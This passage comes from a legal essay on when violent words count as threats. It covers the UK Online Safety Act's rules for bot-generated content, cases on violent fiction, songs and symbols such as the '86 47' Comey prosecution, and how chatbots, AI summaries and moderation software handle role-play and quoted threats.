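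Who sees the notice also matters. The journalist was a ChatGPT user and had the warnings in front of him, but the woman who gets an agent's email has never agreed to any terms of service, so a reasonable person in her position would not know about them. A line such as "written by AI, may contain errors" in every email would not help much, because human harassers could copy it as easily as Elonis's disclaimers.

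Warnings might even count against the company. An operator that tells customers its agent may send hostile messages can't easily deny that it knew of the risk. Under Cason's approach, however, that knowledge alone would not be enough.

### Britain's assumed controller

British law specifies whose state of mind counts, but only for deciding what online services must treat as illegal. The Online Safety Act gives many services duties about illegal content, meaning content that amounts to one of certain offences. Most of these offences, including the threatening communications offence in section 181, require a mental state. A platform that finds a menacing post from a bot therefore has the same problem as an American prosecutor, and the Act deals with it in three steps.

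1. Under section 59(12), content can amount to an offence even though a bot or other automated tool generated it. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that this covers the conduct part of an offence and leaves the mental part open.
2. Section 192, headed *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets the standard for the platform's decision. The platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. It works from the relevant information reasonably available to it.
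3. Under section 192(7), if a bot generated the content, the platform applies that standard to the person "who may be assumed to control the bot or tool". If it knows who actually controls the bot, it considers that person instead.

Suppose an automated account posts "I will hurt you on Friday" to a local councillor. The platform assumes that somebody runs the account and asks whether that person probably wanted the councillor to fear the threat, or was reckless about it. The wording alone may justify that inference, in which case the platform must treat the post as illegal. But suppose the account's owner then produces records showing that he had told an AI agent to argue about parking charges and had no reason to expect violence. The platform now has to consider his real state of mind, and it may no longer have grounds to treat the post as illegal, even though the wording is the same.

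Winston Taylor, a law firm, writes that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot's actions can be ascribed to its provider or user. That overlooks section 192(7), at least for platforms' judgements. The firm's suggestion that intent is easier to infer with a rules-based bot than with an unpredictable AI model is more convincing. Somebody wrote the rules-based bot's sentences, so the author a platform assumes is usually real, but with a language model the platform may be assuming a person who never existed. Section 192(7) also doesn't make the controller guilty of anything, and a prosecutor under section 181 would still have to prove what an actual person intended or risked.

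Many chatbot conversations fall outside these rules. According to the regulator, Ofcom, as described in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot service if users can interact only with the chatbot, it can't search multiple websites, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a service, Rei-Anderson doubts that the duties apply to replies in a private chat, because the duties of user-to-user services concern content that other users may encounter. In 2024, Ofcom took a broader view of chatbots that users create and share. On Rei-Anderson's reading, a companion character's jealous threats against its own user would probably fall outside the illegal content duties.

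Ministers Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt acknowledged the problem when they proposed a new power to amend the Act, describing the Act's application to generative AI as "uneven" (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The power is now in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The section allows the government to impose illegal content duties on AI services by regulation and requires a progress report by December 31, 2026.

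According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the government opened a consultation on December 8 that runs until January 26, 2027, and plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. It is asking which services to cover and what to require of them. Its proposals extend to tools that act on a user's behalf.

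If the government extends the duties without changing section 192(7), private chats will produce strange results. The person who controls a companion chatbot may be the company that runs it, in which case the company would have to judge whether it had been reckless about frightening its own customer. If the controller is instead the user, who chose the character and wrote its instructions, the user is both the assumed author of the threat and its target.

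## When do fiction and role-play stop violent words from being a threat?

If a user asks a companion chatbot to play a jealous lover, a threat from that character may be part of a story the user wanted. The threat then has a fictional frame, which means that speaker and audience both understand the words as part of a story or role-play. American courts have considered how much such a frame protects human writers in cases about violent stories, a school poem and two songs.

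### Jake Baker's stories

In January 1995 Jake Baker, a student at the University of Michigan, posted a story to a public internet newsgroup for sexual fiction. It described the torture, rape and murder of a young woman named after one of his classmates. After someone alerted the university, security staff searched his room and computer with his consent. They found a second story, which included the classmate's real address, and emails in which Baker and a man calling himself Arthur Gonda discussed hurting women and girls. Baker spent about a month in custody, until he was judged in a psychological evaluation to pose no threat.

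Most of the publicity was about the classmate's name in Baker's story, but prosecutors left the story out of the final indictment and charged him only over the emails, so no court decided whether the story was a threat. In *United States of America v. Jake Baker and Arthur Gonda*, the trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, dismissed the charges. It reasoned that a statement is not a threat if no one who could be expected to receive it would take it as expressing a serious intention to injure someone.

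In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one but gave a different reason. The majority held that a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would take it as a serious expression of an intention to inflict bodily harm and would also see it as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. A hoax bomb call meets the second condition because the caller amuses himself by frightening people. The emails did not meet it, because Baker and Gonda seemed to be building a friendship on shared fantasies. The dissenting judge thought the majority had added a requirement that Congress never wrote, and he read the emails as a real plan to abduct and kill someone.

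The majority's reasoning would hold even if the dissenter were right about the plan. Two men who sincerely plan a murder in private may be guilty of conspiracy, but they aren't threatening the victim. Similarly, someone who writes violent stories about a real person with a chatbot and shows them to nobody may be dangerous, but he hasn't yet tried to intimidate anyone.

### A poem labeled "Dark Poetry"

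In March 2001, a 15-year-old known in court papers as George T. had been at his California high school for about two weeks when he asked a classmate, Mary, whether there was a poetry class. He handed her some poems and a note in which he said they described his feelings and asked whether they described hers. In one, labeled "Dark Poetry", the narrator says he "can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students". Eleven days earlier, a student at another California school had shot and killed two others. Mary left the campus in fear. Another girl, Erin, pocketed her copy unread and broke down in tears when she read it later in the vice-principal's office.

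A juvenile court found that George had threatened both girls and sent him to juvenile hall for 100 days, but the Supreme Court of California reversed in *In re George T.* (2004). The state's law covers only threats that are unequivocal, unconditional, immediate and specific enough to convey a serious purpose and an immediate prospect that the speaker will act. The poem's narrator says that he can kill students, not that he will. Mary had misquoted the poem to her teacher as saying he was "going to be" the next person to bring a gun. The circumstances didn't resolve the ambiguity either, since George had not quarreled with the girls or made any menacing gesture.

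The genre also helped him. The court compared the poem to the work of confessional poets such as Sylvia Plath, who wrote about violent and harrowing experiences. But it rejected a request from J. M. Coetzee, Neil Gaiman and other writers for a strong presumption that poems are not threats. As an example of a poem that would be a threat, it gave a "Roses are red" verse ending "I'm going to kill you, and your family too".

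Justice Marvin Baxter agreed with the result but called Mary's terror entirely reasonable. George's friends used to joke about being "the next Columbine kid", a reference to the 1999 school shooting in Colorado. He testified that Erin had heard those jokes, but there is no sign that Mary had. According to Baxter, George also acknowledged that students who didn't know he was kidding would take his words as threats. That sounds close to recklessness, which has been enough to punish a threat under the First Amendment since *Counterman*. George won because of what he wrote and because the California law set strict requirements for a conviction.

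### Songs for a judge and two policemen

Franklin Delano Jeffries II was in a long dispute in Tennessee over visits with his daughter. Five days before a hearing, he posted a video of himself performing "Daughter's Love", a song that mixes tender lines about fatherhood with warnings to the judge. "Take my child and I'll take your life," he sang, and he told the judge to "do the right thing" on July 14, the hearing date. He sent the link to 29 Facebook users, including a television station and a state legislator. He took the video down after 25 hours, but his ex-wife's sister had already told the judge about it.

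A jury convicted Jeffries, and he received 18 months. Several of the messages he sent with the link asked people to give it to the judge, so it is hard to believe his lawyer's claim, quoted by The Daily Dot, that he "never dreamed this message would get back to the judge."

In *United States v. Jeffries* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld Jeffries's conviction. The court accepted that a song, a poem or a comedy routine can make a threat seem unreal. But it said the music alone wouldn't have protected Bob Dylan if he had ended "Hurricane", his protest song about the boxer Rubin Carter, with a threat to kill the trial judge. Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who wrote the decision, also wrote a separate opinion doubting the objective test he had applied, because every dictionary he consulted defined a threat partly by the speaker's intention. The Sixth Circuit's jury instructions now treat both this decision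 and the one about Baker as partly superseded by *Elonis*.

The other song came from Pittsburgh, where Jamal Knox and a friend were facing charges after a traffic stop in which police found heroin, cash and a loaded gun. Before the trial they recorded a rap that named two officers who were due to testify against them. Knox mentioned when the officers' shift ended and "where you sleep", and complained that the police had taken his money. A third person put the song on YouTube. One of the officers gave the song as one of his reasons for leaving the Pittsburgh force, and the other received a security detail.

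In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld Knox's convictions for making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses. The court thought a purely objective test was no longer enough for a criminal conviction, so it examined whether the evidence supported the trial judge's finding that Knox meant to intimidate the police officers named in his song. Some features suggested a performance, such as his stage name, "Mayhem Mal", and an apparently invented "ghetto superstar committee". The court thought the officers' names and the grievances against them outweighed these features. It also refused to treat all threats made in a particular musical style as protected, however severe they were.

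The court drew a weak inference from one of Knox's lyrics. He raps that his mother told him not to put the song on CD but that he will make the city believe him, and the court took this as a sign that he knew he had gone beyond fantasy. Jeffries similarly sang that he was "not kidding". But narrators in fiction often insist that their story is true, and a rapper who plays a dangerous man has good reason to say that he isn't playing. The same problem arises with a chatbot. "This isn't a game anymore" could mean that the role-play has ended, or it could be part of the role-play.

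### What outweighed the art

Jeffries and Knox each addressed real people in their songs, while George's poem named nobody. But naming a real person can't be enough to make a work a threat. A thriller may have an assassin target a serving president, and readers don't conclude that the novelist wants to shoot him. Both songs also tied the violence to an actual quarrel and an approaching court date. Knox's lines about the officers' shift and homes suggested that he could find them, which listeners didn't need to know for the song to work.

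Jeffries made an explicit demand. Knox's demand was less direct, but he rapped that the police "won't keep" taking his money, and he was about to face these officers in court. George wanted to know whether Mary felt the same way.

Whether the speaker delivers the words himself does not settle whether they are a threat. George won even though he handed his poem to the girls himself, while Knox lost over a song that someone else had uploaded. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania noted that Knox and his friend had made earlier videos that ended up online, so they either intended this one to be published or knew it would be.

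The wording also matters, but it has to be read in context. The word "can" helped George win his case, yet the Sixth Circuit listed "I can shoot you. I can kill you" among Jeffries's threats. Before those lines, Jeffries had already promised to kill the judge if the judge didn't stop.

The audiences also knew different things about the speakers. George was new, and Mary knew him only slightly. The Pittsburgh officers knew that police had found a loaded gun near Knox's feet. Knox was later acquitted of the gun charges, but the officers saw the video well before that.

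### The same lyrics under another label

Courts expect a reasonable listener to know that violent lyrics are often not meant literally. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, tested how people read them. In their first online experiment, 126 Americans read a verse from a Kingston Trio folk song in which the narrator shoots a deputy and goes home to bed. The researchers randomly told each person that the verse came from either a rap song or a country song. Everyone then rated 14 statements about the lyrics on a nine-point scale. People who thought the verse was rap judged it more negatively overall, found it more literal and more strongly supported regulating it.

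A second experiment used a fight scene from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue" and left out anyone who recognized it. Among the remaining 231 people, the average negative rating was 4.69 with the rap label and 4.20 with the country label. The average literalness ratings were 4.81 and 4.31, respectively.

The third experiment, with 314 people, used the Kingston Trio lyrics again and added a group that saw no label. It also told participants whether the songwriter was black or white, which made no detectable difference. The average negative rating was 4.72 for rap, 4.10 for country and 4.06 without a label. The rap label had therefore made the lyrics less acceptable, while the country label had not made them more acceptable.

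This time, however, the label had no significant effect on how literal the lyrics seemed. That matters because a juror in a threats case has to decide whether the singer is serious, and finding the song offensive shouldn't count. The evidence that the rap label makes people dislike violent lyrics more is stronger than the evidence that it makes people take them more literally. Unlike Knox's lyrics, the lyrics in these experiments also did not threaten an identifiable person.

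An experiment published by the psychologist Fischoff in 1999 tested how lyrics affect their author's reputation. Participants read about an 18-year-old African American man who was a track champion with good grades. Some also learned that he was on trial for murdering a former girlfriend, and some saw violent, sexually explicit rap lyrics that he had supposedly written. The lyrics made participants think him more capable of murder. The lyrics alone also damaged their view of his character more than the murder charge alone did.

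Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, repeated this experiment with 300 people in Australia and the United States, but presented the lyrics as coming from the young man's favorite song. On a six-point scale, participants rated him 2.37 for being capable of murder when they were told about neither the lyrics nor the charge. Adding only the lyrics raised the rating to 3.24, about the same as adding only the charge (3.21).

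In a second study of 504 people, Putter and colleagues gave everyone the lyrics but labeled them as rap, metal, electronic dance music or pop, or left them unlabeled. The label had no detectable effect on how capable of murder the fan seemed. About four in five participants thought the lyrics were rap whatever the label, which may explain why the result differs from Dunbar's. A label probably matters most when the words could belong to several genres, as the Johnny Cash verse could. Participants with a better opinion of rap thought the fan less capable of murder.

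Writing in a genre that is supposed to protect a writer can therefore count against him. Jurors who distrust rap may take the style itself as a sign that the rapper is violent, while someone who knew the genre well might hear a stock character. In Knox's trial, a police officer who had picked up local slang on the job explained what the lyrics meant. These experiments didn't involve chatbots, but readers might judge the same menacing lines from a model more harshly if the user had asked for a rap rather than a murder mystery.

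### When the reader is also a co-author

In a role-play, the user helps write the story as she reads it, whereas a novel is finished before anyone buys it and its cover usually shows that it is fiction. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to play a vampire while she plays a villager. When the vampire says "I know where you live, and I will hurt you on Friday", she knows that "you" means the villager, because she invented that character. The model doesn't need to understand this for the threat to remain part of the fiction. On Mallory's view of chatbots as props in make-believe, the user's imagination can be enough.

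The fictional frame therefore depends on her still sharing it. If she types "please stop, you're scaring me", she may be speaking for herself or for the villager, who would say the same thing. A human partner would probably hear the change in her voice or ask. If she means it herself and the chatbot treats it as dialogue, it will make the vampire crueler, and she will be reading threats in a game she has tried to leave. The case is clearer if she writes that she is no longer playing and the threats continue. The threats then resemble, at least to her, the messages Counterman sent after the singer had blocked him.

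Some users may not understand that the story is fiction. An eight-year-old may know that vampires don't exist and still believe that the one in the chat will come on Friday. An adult who has spent months with an AI companion may have lost track of which parts are invented. The reasonable-listener standard is meant to exclude people who are unusually easy to frighten, but children aren't unusual users of an app that attracts children. The Eastern District of Michigan's approach would account for this, because it judges words by the people who will foreseeably receive them.

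The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death shows how attached a user can become to a character, though the case was not about threats. Someone can know that a character comes from a television series and still care very much what it says. A user who knows that a character is fictional may also still be frightened by it.

Real details can also make a threat in the story seem aimed at the user. If the vampire gives the user's own street and apartment number instead of describing the villager's cottage, "you" seems to mean the user herself. How alarming this is depends on where the address came from. If she put it into the story to make it scarier, she knows why it is there. But if she mentioned it weeks ago, when she asked the same companion about a delivery, and has forgotten, it looks as if something has been keeping track of her, much as Knox seemed to know the officers' routine.

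A story can also stop looking like fiction when it reaches someone else. If the woman names the vampire's next victim after her sister, and a friend forwards the chat to the sister, the sister sees her own name and a description of her death without the hours of silliness before it. Her fear could be as reasonable as Mary's, but the friend hasn't threatened her by forwarding the chat, particularly if he meant to warn her, and neither has the woman if she had no idea he would forward it.

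### Mr. Hale takes out the trash

A novelist asks a chatbot to write a villain's speech for a scene in which a gangster corners a fictional retired judge, Mr. Hale: "I know you put your trash out on Thursdays, Mr. Hale. This Thursday I'll be behind your hedge with a hammer." On Searle's account, the novelist is only pretending to report a threat, and readers know that. A real Mr. Hale who came across the page might find the coincidence unsettling, but he would have no reason to think the gangster was threatening him.

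Another user makes the same request and gets the same speech. He also calls it a story, but Mr. Hale is his neighbor, who does put his trash out on Thursdays and has been complaining about the user's dog. Unless the user mentions this, nothing in the conversation distinguishes his request from the novelist's. Even if he does, he could be a novelist who borrows from life or someone using the story as a pretext to get a threat written.

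While the speech stays on the user's screen, he hasn't threatened Mr. Hale. He may just be venting, which is how George T. explained his poetry. If he prints the speech, titles it "A Short Story" and leaves it on Mr. Hale's windshield, the title will do little to protect him, because Mr. Hale never agreed to read fiction and recognizes the name, the day, the hedge and the quarrel. Adding an offer from the villain to stay away if the complaints stop would make the speech a demand as well. Even if the user says he expected a laugh, he was at least reckless if he realized that Mr. Hale could well take the speech seriously and left it there anyway.

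Suppose the user posts the story to an online writing group instead. Members in other cities will assume Mr. Hale is invented, so for them the story is still fiction. But one member lives on the same street, recognizes the hedge and shows Mr. Hale the post. Mr. Hale has as much reason to be afraid as if he had found it on his car. The user's guilt would depend on what he expected. If he knew a neighbor was in the group, or had asked people to pass the story on, he would be in much the same position as Jeffries. If he had chosen a group of strangers so that nobody would recognize Mr. Hale, it would be hard to show that he was even reckless.

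## How are quoted threats and violent symbols of protest to be read?

People often repeat threats without making them, as when a witness reads one out in court or a newspaper prints one. Likewise, the group member who showed Mr. Hale the full story, including the part about the hammer, was not threatening him and probably did him a favor.

Philosophers explain this by distinguishing use from mention. In "Boston is crowded", the speaker uses the name to talk about a city. In "'Boston' has six letters", she mentions the name to talk about the word itself. Similarly, a man who tells his neighbor "I will hurt you" uses those words, and the neighbor who tells the police "He said 'I will hurt you'" mentions them.

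A reader who learns that threatening words are a quotation still needs to find out who said them. A threat that a neighbor quotes to the police came from a real person, unlike a villain's line in a novel.

### Summaries, messengers and reposts

Suppose a woman's AI assistant summarizes her inbox and includes the line "A stranger writes that he knows where you live and will hurt you on Friday." The line has no quotation marks and changes the stranger's "I" to "he", but it still reports his words. The assistant can't control what he does on Friday, so if the line is more than a report, it is a warning. A useful summary would also give the sender's email address and exact wording, because the police will want them.

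Only a few words in the summary attribute the threat to its sender, and they are easy to lose. If a phone notification shortens the summary to "I know where you live, and I will hurt you on Friday" and shows it under the assistant's logo, the woman could reasonably think that the assistant wrote it. A summary can also hide the threat. "A stranger would like to see you on Friday" might get past a filter for violent language, but it would leave her worse off than no summary at all.

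Now suppose her former partner, Daniel, has his own assistant email her: "Daniel asked me to tell you that he is coming on Friday and that you'll be sorry." Like the summary, this email is grammatically a report, but it delivers Daniel's threat. Likewise, a gangster's messenger who says "the boss is going to break your legs" can't excuse himself by saying he was only quoting.

The difference is in what the person or program passing on the words is doing, and for whom. Daniel's assistant is carrying out his plan to frighten her. A friend who forwards the same email with the note "I think you should call the police" is trying to protect her, even if Daniel would be delighted that she saw it. The threat is Daniel's in both cases. Unlike the courier with the sealed envelope, a human messenger who knew what the message said might share the blame, because he would have realized how she would take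 it.

People can also adopt words they repeat. If someone reposts "I'm going to shoot the mayor" and adds "Finally, a man with guts", he has mentioned the threat and approved of it. He hasn't said he will shoot anyone, so his post is closer to encouragement than to a threat of his own. If he instead adds "Me too" and sends it to the mayor, he is using the words as his own.

Translation is usually simpler. An interpreter in court says "I will kill you" in the first person, and everyone understands that "I" refers to the witness or the defendant. But a translator also has to decide how strong an expression is, and a literal translation can make a routine insult or slogan sound like a death threat.

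### Software that confuses quoting with saying

Automated moderation has long had trouble recognizing when words are mentioned rather than used. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), by Gligoric and colleagues, cites a 2018 study in which quoted abuse was one source of false alarms. In a typical example, someone reported deleting a comment that called a group of people dumb, and the classifier flagged the report because of the insult, without taking the deletion into account.

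Gligoric and colleagues studied counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. Such replies often have to repeat the claim they reject. The researchers tested whether language models could tell use from mention, and whether they could detect hate speech and misinformation. Mistakes on the first task carried over to the second, so the models flagged people who were arguing against the offending content. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. The study tested models available in early 2024 or before, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do.

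Mistaking a quoted threat for a real one would silence the victim. A woman who posts screenshots of Daniel's threatening messages to ask for advice has more menacing text on her page than he has on his. Gligoric and colleagues describe Meta guidelines that advised people on how to write counterspeech so that it would not be mislabeled as hate speech. The advice is practical, but following it means that people responding to abuse have to write to suit the software.

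A filter that ignored everything inside quotation marks would be easy to evade. Daniel could write "As the poet said, 'I will hurt you on Friday'" when no poet had said it.

### A cross in a yard and a cross in a field

Symbols have no quotation marks or pronouns, so viewers depend even more on the setting to interpret them. The leading American case is *Virginia v. Black*, which supplied the definition of a true threat. It combined cases about two cross burnings in Virginia in 1998.

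In May, James Jubilee, a black man who had moved to Virginia Beach a few months earlier, had a dispute with the family next door. He had asked about gunshots behind their house and learned that the son, Richard Elliott, used the backyard as a firing range. Elliott, Jonathan O'Mara and a third man then drove onto Jubilee's lawn at night, planted a cross and tried to burn it. The next morning, Jubilee found the partly burned cross about 20 feet from his house. He testified that it made him very nervous because he did not know what would come next.

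In August, Barry Black led a Ku Klux Klan rally of about 25 to 30 people in a field in Carroll County, with the landowner's permission. A woman who watched from a nearby lawn said she heard one speaker say he would love to take a rifle and shoot black people at random. At the end, the group circled a cross at least 25 feet tall and burned it while "Amazing Grace" played over loudspeakers. Drivers could see it from the road. The woman said she was scared, and the sheriff arrested Black.

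Virginia had made it a crime to burn a cross in public, or on someone else's property, with the intent to intimidate. Under the law, the burning itself was "prima facie" evidence of that intent, meaning it could be enough to prove intent if the defendant did not rebut it. The judge at Black's trial told the jury they could infer his intent from the burning alone.

The Supreme Court held that a state may ban cross burning meant to intimidate, and may single out this symbol because the Klan had so often burned crosses to warn of coming violence. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, rejected a provision that let juries infer this intent from the burning alone. Klan members also burned crosses at their own gatherings to express their ideology and solidarity, and filmmakers had burned them for movies such as *Mississippi Burning*. The provision allowed a jury to convict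 without considering whether the burning had one of these other purposes.

Three other justices would have struck down the whole law for singling out one symbol. Justice Thomas would have upheld all of it. He regarded burning a cross as terrorizing conduct, not expression, so he saw no free speech problem. His view fits the history of the symbol and what happened to Jubilee, but it doesn't easily account for a cross burned on a movie set.

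Black's conviction could not stand. The Court sent the cases of Elliott and O'Mara back to Virginia's highest court, which upheld their convictions in 2004.

Whether a cross burns on a lawn or at a rally does not settle whether it is a threat. Black's rally included talk of shooting people, and passing drivers could see its cross. Without finding the cross harmless, the justices required the state to prove what Black meant by it with evidence beyond the burning itself. Such evidence against Elliott and O'Mara included a quarrel, a trespass and the choice of a particular man's house.

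### The seashells

The numbers "86 47" have no violent history like that of the burning cross, which almost every American knows, and in 2026 federal prosecutors and protesters disputed what the numbers mean.

On May 15, 2025, former FBI director James Comey posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells arranged on a North Carolina beach to read "86 47", with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk." Comey was a prominent critic of Donald Trump, the 47th president, who had fired him in 2017. "Eighty-six" began as 1930s soda-counter slang for an item that had sold out, and it came to mean throwing something or someone out. Merriam-Webster notes that it has recently been used to mean "kill" but leaves that sense out of the definition because it is new and rare.

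Trump said Comey was calling for his assassination. Comey deleted the post within hours, writing that he had assumed the shells were a political message and "didn't realize some folks associate those numbers with violence." On April 28, 2026, a grand jury indicted Comey on charges of threatening the president and transmitting a threat across state lines.

### The flag

While Comey's case was beginning, a court in Washington had to interpret the same numbers on a flag. Accountability NOW USA, a group that wants Congress to remove Trump, runs a round-the-clock demonstration outside a courthouse on National Park Service land. In October 2025, a volunteer bought a red, white and blue "8647" flag from Amazon, and the group displayed it on and off.

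According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), two Secret Service officers came on May 12 to ask about the flag after someone phoned to complain. The volunteer on duty said she had never heard of the numbers meaning anything except that Trump shouldn't be in office. An officer asked whether she had any ill will towards Trump, and she answered, "I want Trump to live forever and rot in jail where he belongs." The officer said that was all he needed to know. About 25 minutes later, two different officers arrived and read the volunteer her rights.

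Two weeks later, at about five in the morning, park police told another volunteer that they were treating the flag as a threat against the president and asked the volunteer to take it down. They warned that putting it back up would violate the group's permit. An officer cited a section of the federal criminal code that does not exist.

On June 1, Judge Randolph Moss temporarily blocked the government from acting against the flag, and on June 29 he ruled for the group. In the accompanying *Order* (2026), he declared that the flag was neither a true threat nor incitement. He based his decision on how a reasonable observer would understand the flag, but thought the group would probably also win on the subjective test, because all the evidence showed that it had no wish to threaten anyone.

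Such an observer would know that "86" usually means "throw out". She would see the flag hanging from a tent surrounded by four signs that read "IMPEACH. CONVICT. REMOVE." The flag had stars but no knives, skulls or nooses. At one hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that even "remove" on those signs could mean "kill". Moss took this as evidence of how little attention the government was paying to context.

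The government's strongest contextual evidence was another sign from the same demonstration, which read "PARTY AT FLARE WHEN HE'S DEAD." Moss replied that looking forward to a man's death doesn't threaten him, and that Watts had said something worse about President Johnson. Nobody could show that the sign and the flag had been displayed together. Moss's reply is convincing about the sign, but the case would have been slightly harder if the flag had hung beside it.

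The government also cited recent attempts on Trump's life and more than 1,300 Secret Service investigations into uses of the phrase. Moss accepted that political violence was a serious and growing danger. But that danger was the same for everyone who displayed the numbers, so it was not evidence of what this group meant by them. The government also had not shown that any of the investigations had connected the phrase with actual violence.

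He rejected the incitement argument more quickly. A Secret Service official had said that the phrase "can incite" violence, but the law requires speech likely to produce imminent violence. The Secret Service had also left the flag flying for two weeks.

### Who should decide what Comey meant?

Moss's ruling does not bind Judge Louise Flanagan, who is handling Comey's case in North Carolina, and the facts differ. The demonstrator's tent made the flag's meaning obvious, whereas Comey's photograph came with only a remark about a walk.

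*James B. Comey Jr.'s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July, describes earlier political uses of "86". Online shops sold "86 46" shirts when Joe Biden was president, and a Republican congressman once boasted that his side had "86'd" three of the party's leaders. Protesters around the country carried "86 47" signs in the months before Comey's post. The lawyers also argue that even if the post is read as violent, it is political hyperbole, as in *Watts*.

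The United States (2026) answered in August that a jury should decide, because the meaning of the post depends on disputed facts. Prosecutors previewed their evidence. One slang dictionary defines "86" as "to kill, to murder", and a former mob boss told the FBI that everyone in his world used it that way. At least two local residents contacted the police chief about the post. A relative of Comey's texted his wife that the numbers were "a call for violence no matter how you spin it".

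The prosecutors also quoted at length from *FDR Drive*, a thriller by Comey that was due out five days after the post. In the book, a prosecutor pursues a podcaster who names his enemies and hints that someone should deal with them, and whose fans then attack them. The prosecutors described Comey as a "charismatic leader" who did much the same thing.

In *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), his lawyers point out that a novel published on May 20 could not have influenced people who saw the post on May 15. They say the mob boss's testimony would show only that gangsters have a private vocabulary. They also object to defining each number separately and adding the results together. "Golden" means made of gold or looking like it in "golden cup" but not in "golden boy," and they argue that "86 47" likewise has a settled meaning as a whole.

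The defence has the stronger argument on the objective test. A reasonable Instagram user's understanding of the post can't depend on an unpublished novel or gangsters' slang, although the neighbors' complaints are some evidence of how people took it. The novel would be more relevant to Comey's state of mind, since a man who has written about a speaker hiding behind hints has presumably thought about how followers might interpret them. Prosecutors add that two minutes before he posted the photograph, Comey's wife sent him an apparently cropped screenshot of a definition, "to get rid of or refuse service". The screenshot could suggest that he knew the expression was ambiguous, or that he checked and found a harmless meaning. *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway* (2026), by the legal journalist Roger Parloff, reports that an expert called the gangster theory "preposterous".

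The case also raises the problem of repeating someone else's words. Comey says he found the shells already arranged, and his lawyers accuse the government of prosecuting him for publishing "another person's statement". The prosecutors doubt that story but say it would make no difference if it were true, and they seem to be right about that. His own lawyers say that "cool" expressed admiration for the anonymous critic's message, so he was endorsing the message, not neutrally reporting it. But endorsing a message can't make it more threatening than it already was, so the question is still what the numbers mean.

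Comey's lawyers argue that even if his post meant "kill Trump", it wouldn't be a threat, because a threat expresses the speaker's own intention to act. They rely on a 2012 decision by the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers North Carolina, about a man who wrote online that someone "must be killed". The judges held that he had called for others to kill the victim but had not said that he would do it. Trump and his supporters had described Comey's post as a call for assassination, which would make it a question of incitement, but the indictment doesn't mention incitement.

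This argument is strong, but it draws too sharp a line between calling for violence and threatening it. In 2002 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held by six votes to five that posters in the style of "wanted" notices were true threats against the abortion doctors they named. The posters did not say that anyone would hurt the doctors. But three doctors had been murdered after similar posters about them appeared, so a doctor named on a new one had good reason to think he was next. A symbol can therefore become a threat because violence has followed it in the past, as the burning cross did. No one has shown a similar history for "86 47".

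It is less clear whether Flanagan can dismiss the case without a trial. Comey's lawyers discuss *United States v. Burger* (2026), in which an appeals court revived a threats prosecution because the trial judge had decided for himself how role-playing in a particular online game affected the meaning of the words. They argue that a court needs evidence about a game's customs, whereas anybody can understand a public Instagram post. That is mostly persuasive, but both sides have filed many pages of evidence about how people would understand the post, which suggests its meaning may not be obvious.

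The case was still undecided in the autumn. Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026) reports that on September 25 Flanagan moved Comey's arraignment, where he enters a plea, to January 2027 and called the motions to dismiss "ripe for decision". In late October, Roberts found the prosecution comical but thought it might well go to trial (*Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, 2026).

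The dispute has also affected people with far fewer followers. Law & Crime's *Judge hands Comey and others roadmap to attack '8647' cases* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Lee Lawmaster, an Indiana man who had commented "86" on several officials' Facebook pages. He says that an investigator from the state attorney general's office came to his house, brought up Comey's indictment and told him to tone down his political rhetoric. The acting U.S. attorney general, Todd Blanche, had said that the government would not charge everyone who used "8647", but that does little to reassure people who can't tell whether they would be charged.

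### "Death to" and "down with"

A slogan can also be literally more violent than "86 47" but less threatening in practice. In July 2022, someone posted a cartoon in a Persian-language Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader at the time, with his beard forming a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption said "marg bar" Khamenei and his government. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranians have chanted it for decades about leaders and whole countries, often to mean "down with".

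Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the post under its rule against violence and incitement. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post as an exception because it was newsworthy.

In January 2023 the Board decided that the post hadn't needed an exception because it had never broken the rule. In context, the slogan expressed opposition to Khamenei and his government and was not a credible threat to kill him. On that reading, moderators should also leave up other protesters' posts that use the slogan this way, without somebody at Meta first having to notice that each one is newsworthy.

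The Board did not approve the phrase "death to" in every context. As a contrasting example, it said the phrase would carry a real danger if aimed at the novelist Salman Rushdie, because a former Iranian leader had called for his death in 1989 and a man stabbed him in August 2022. It also cited the riot at the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, when politicians were plainly at risk and the crowd spoke English, where "death to" is not a routine political slogan. The Board urged Meta to explain in its public rules when protesters may use rhetorical threats against heads of state.

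A moderator who reads only a translation can't make these distinctions. The slogan can be translated as "death to Khamenei," which is what the marchers literally shout, or as "down with Khamenei," which is what most of them mean, and a moderator needs both to judge the post.

### Telling protest from a threat

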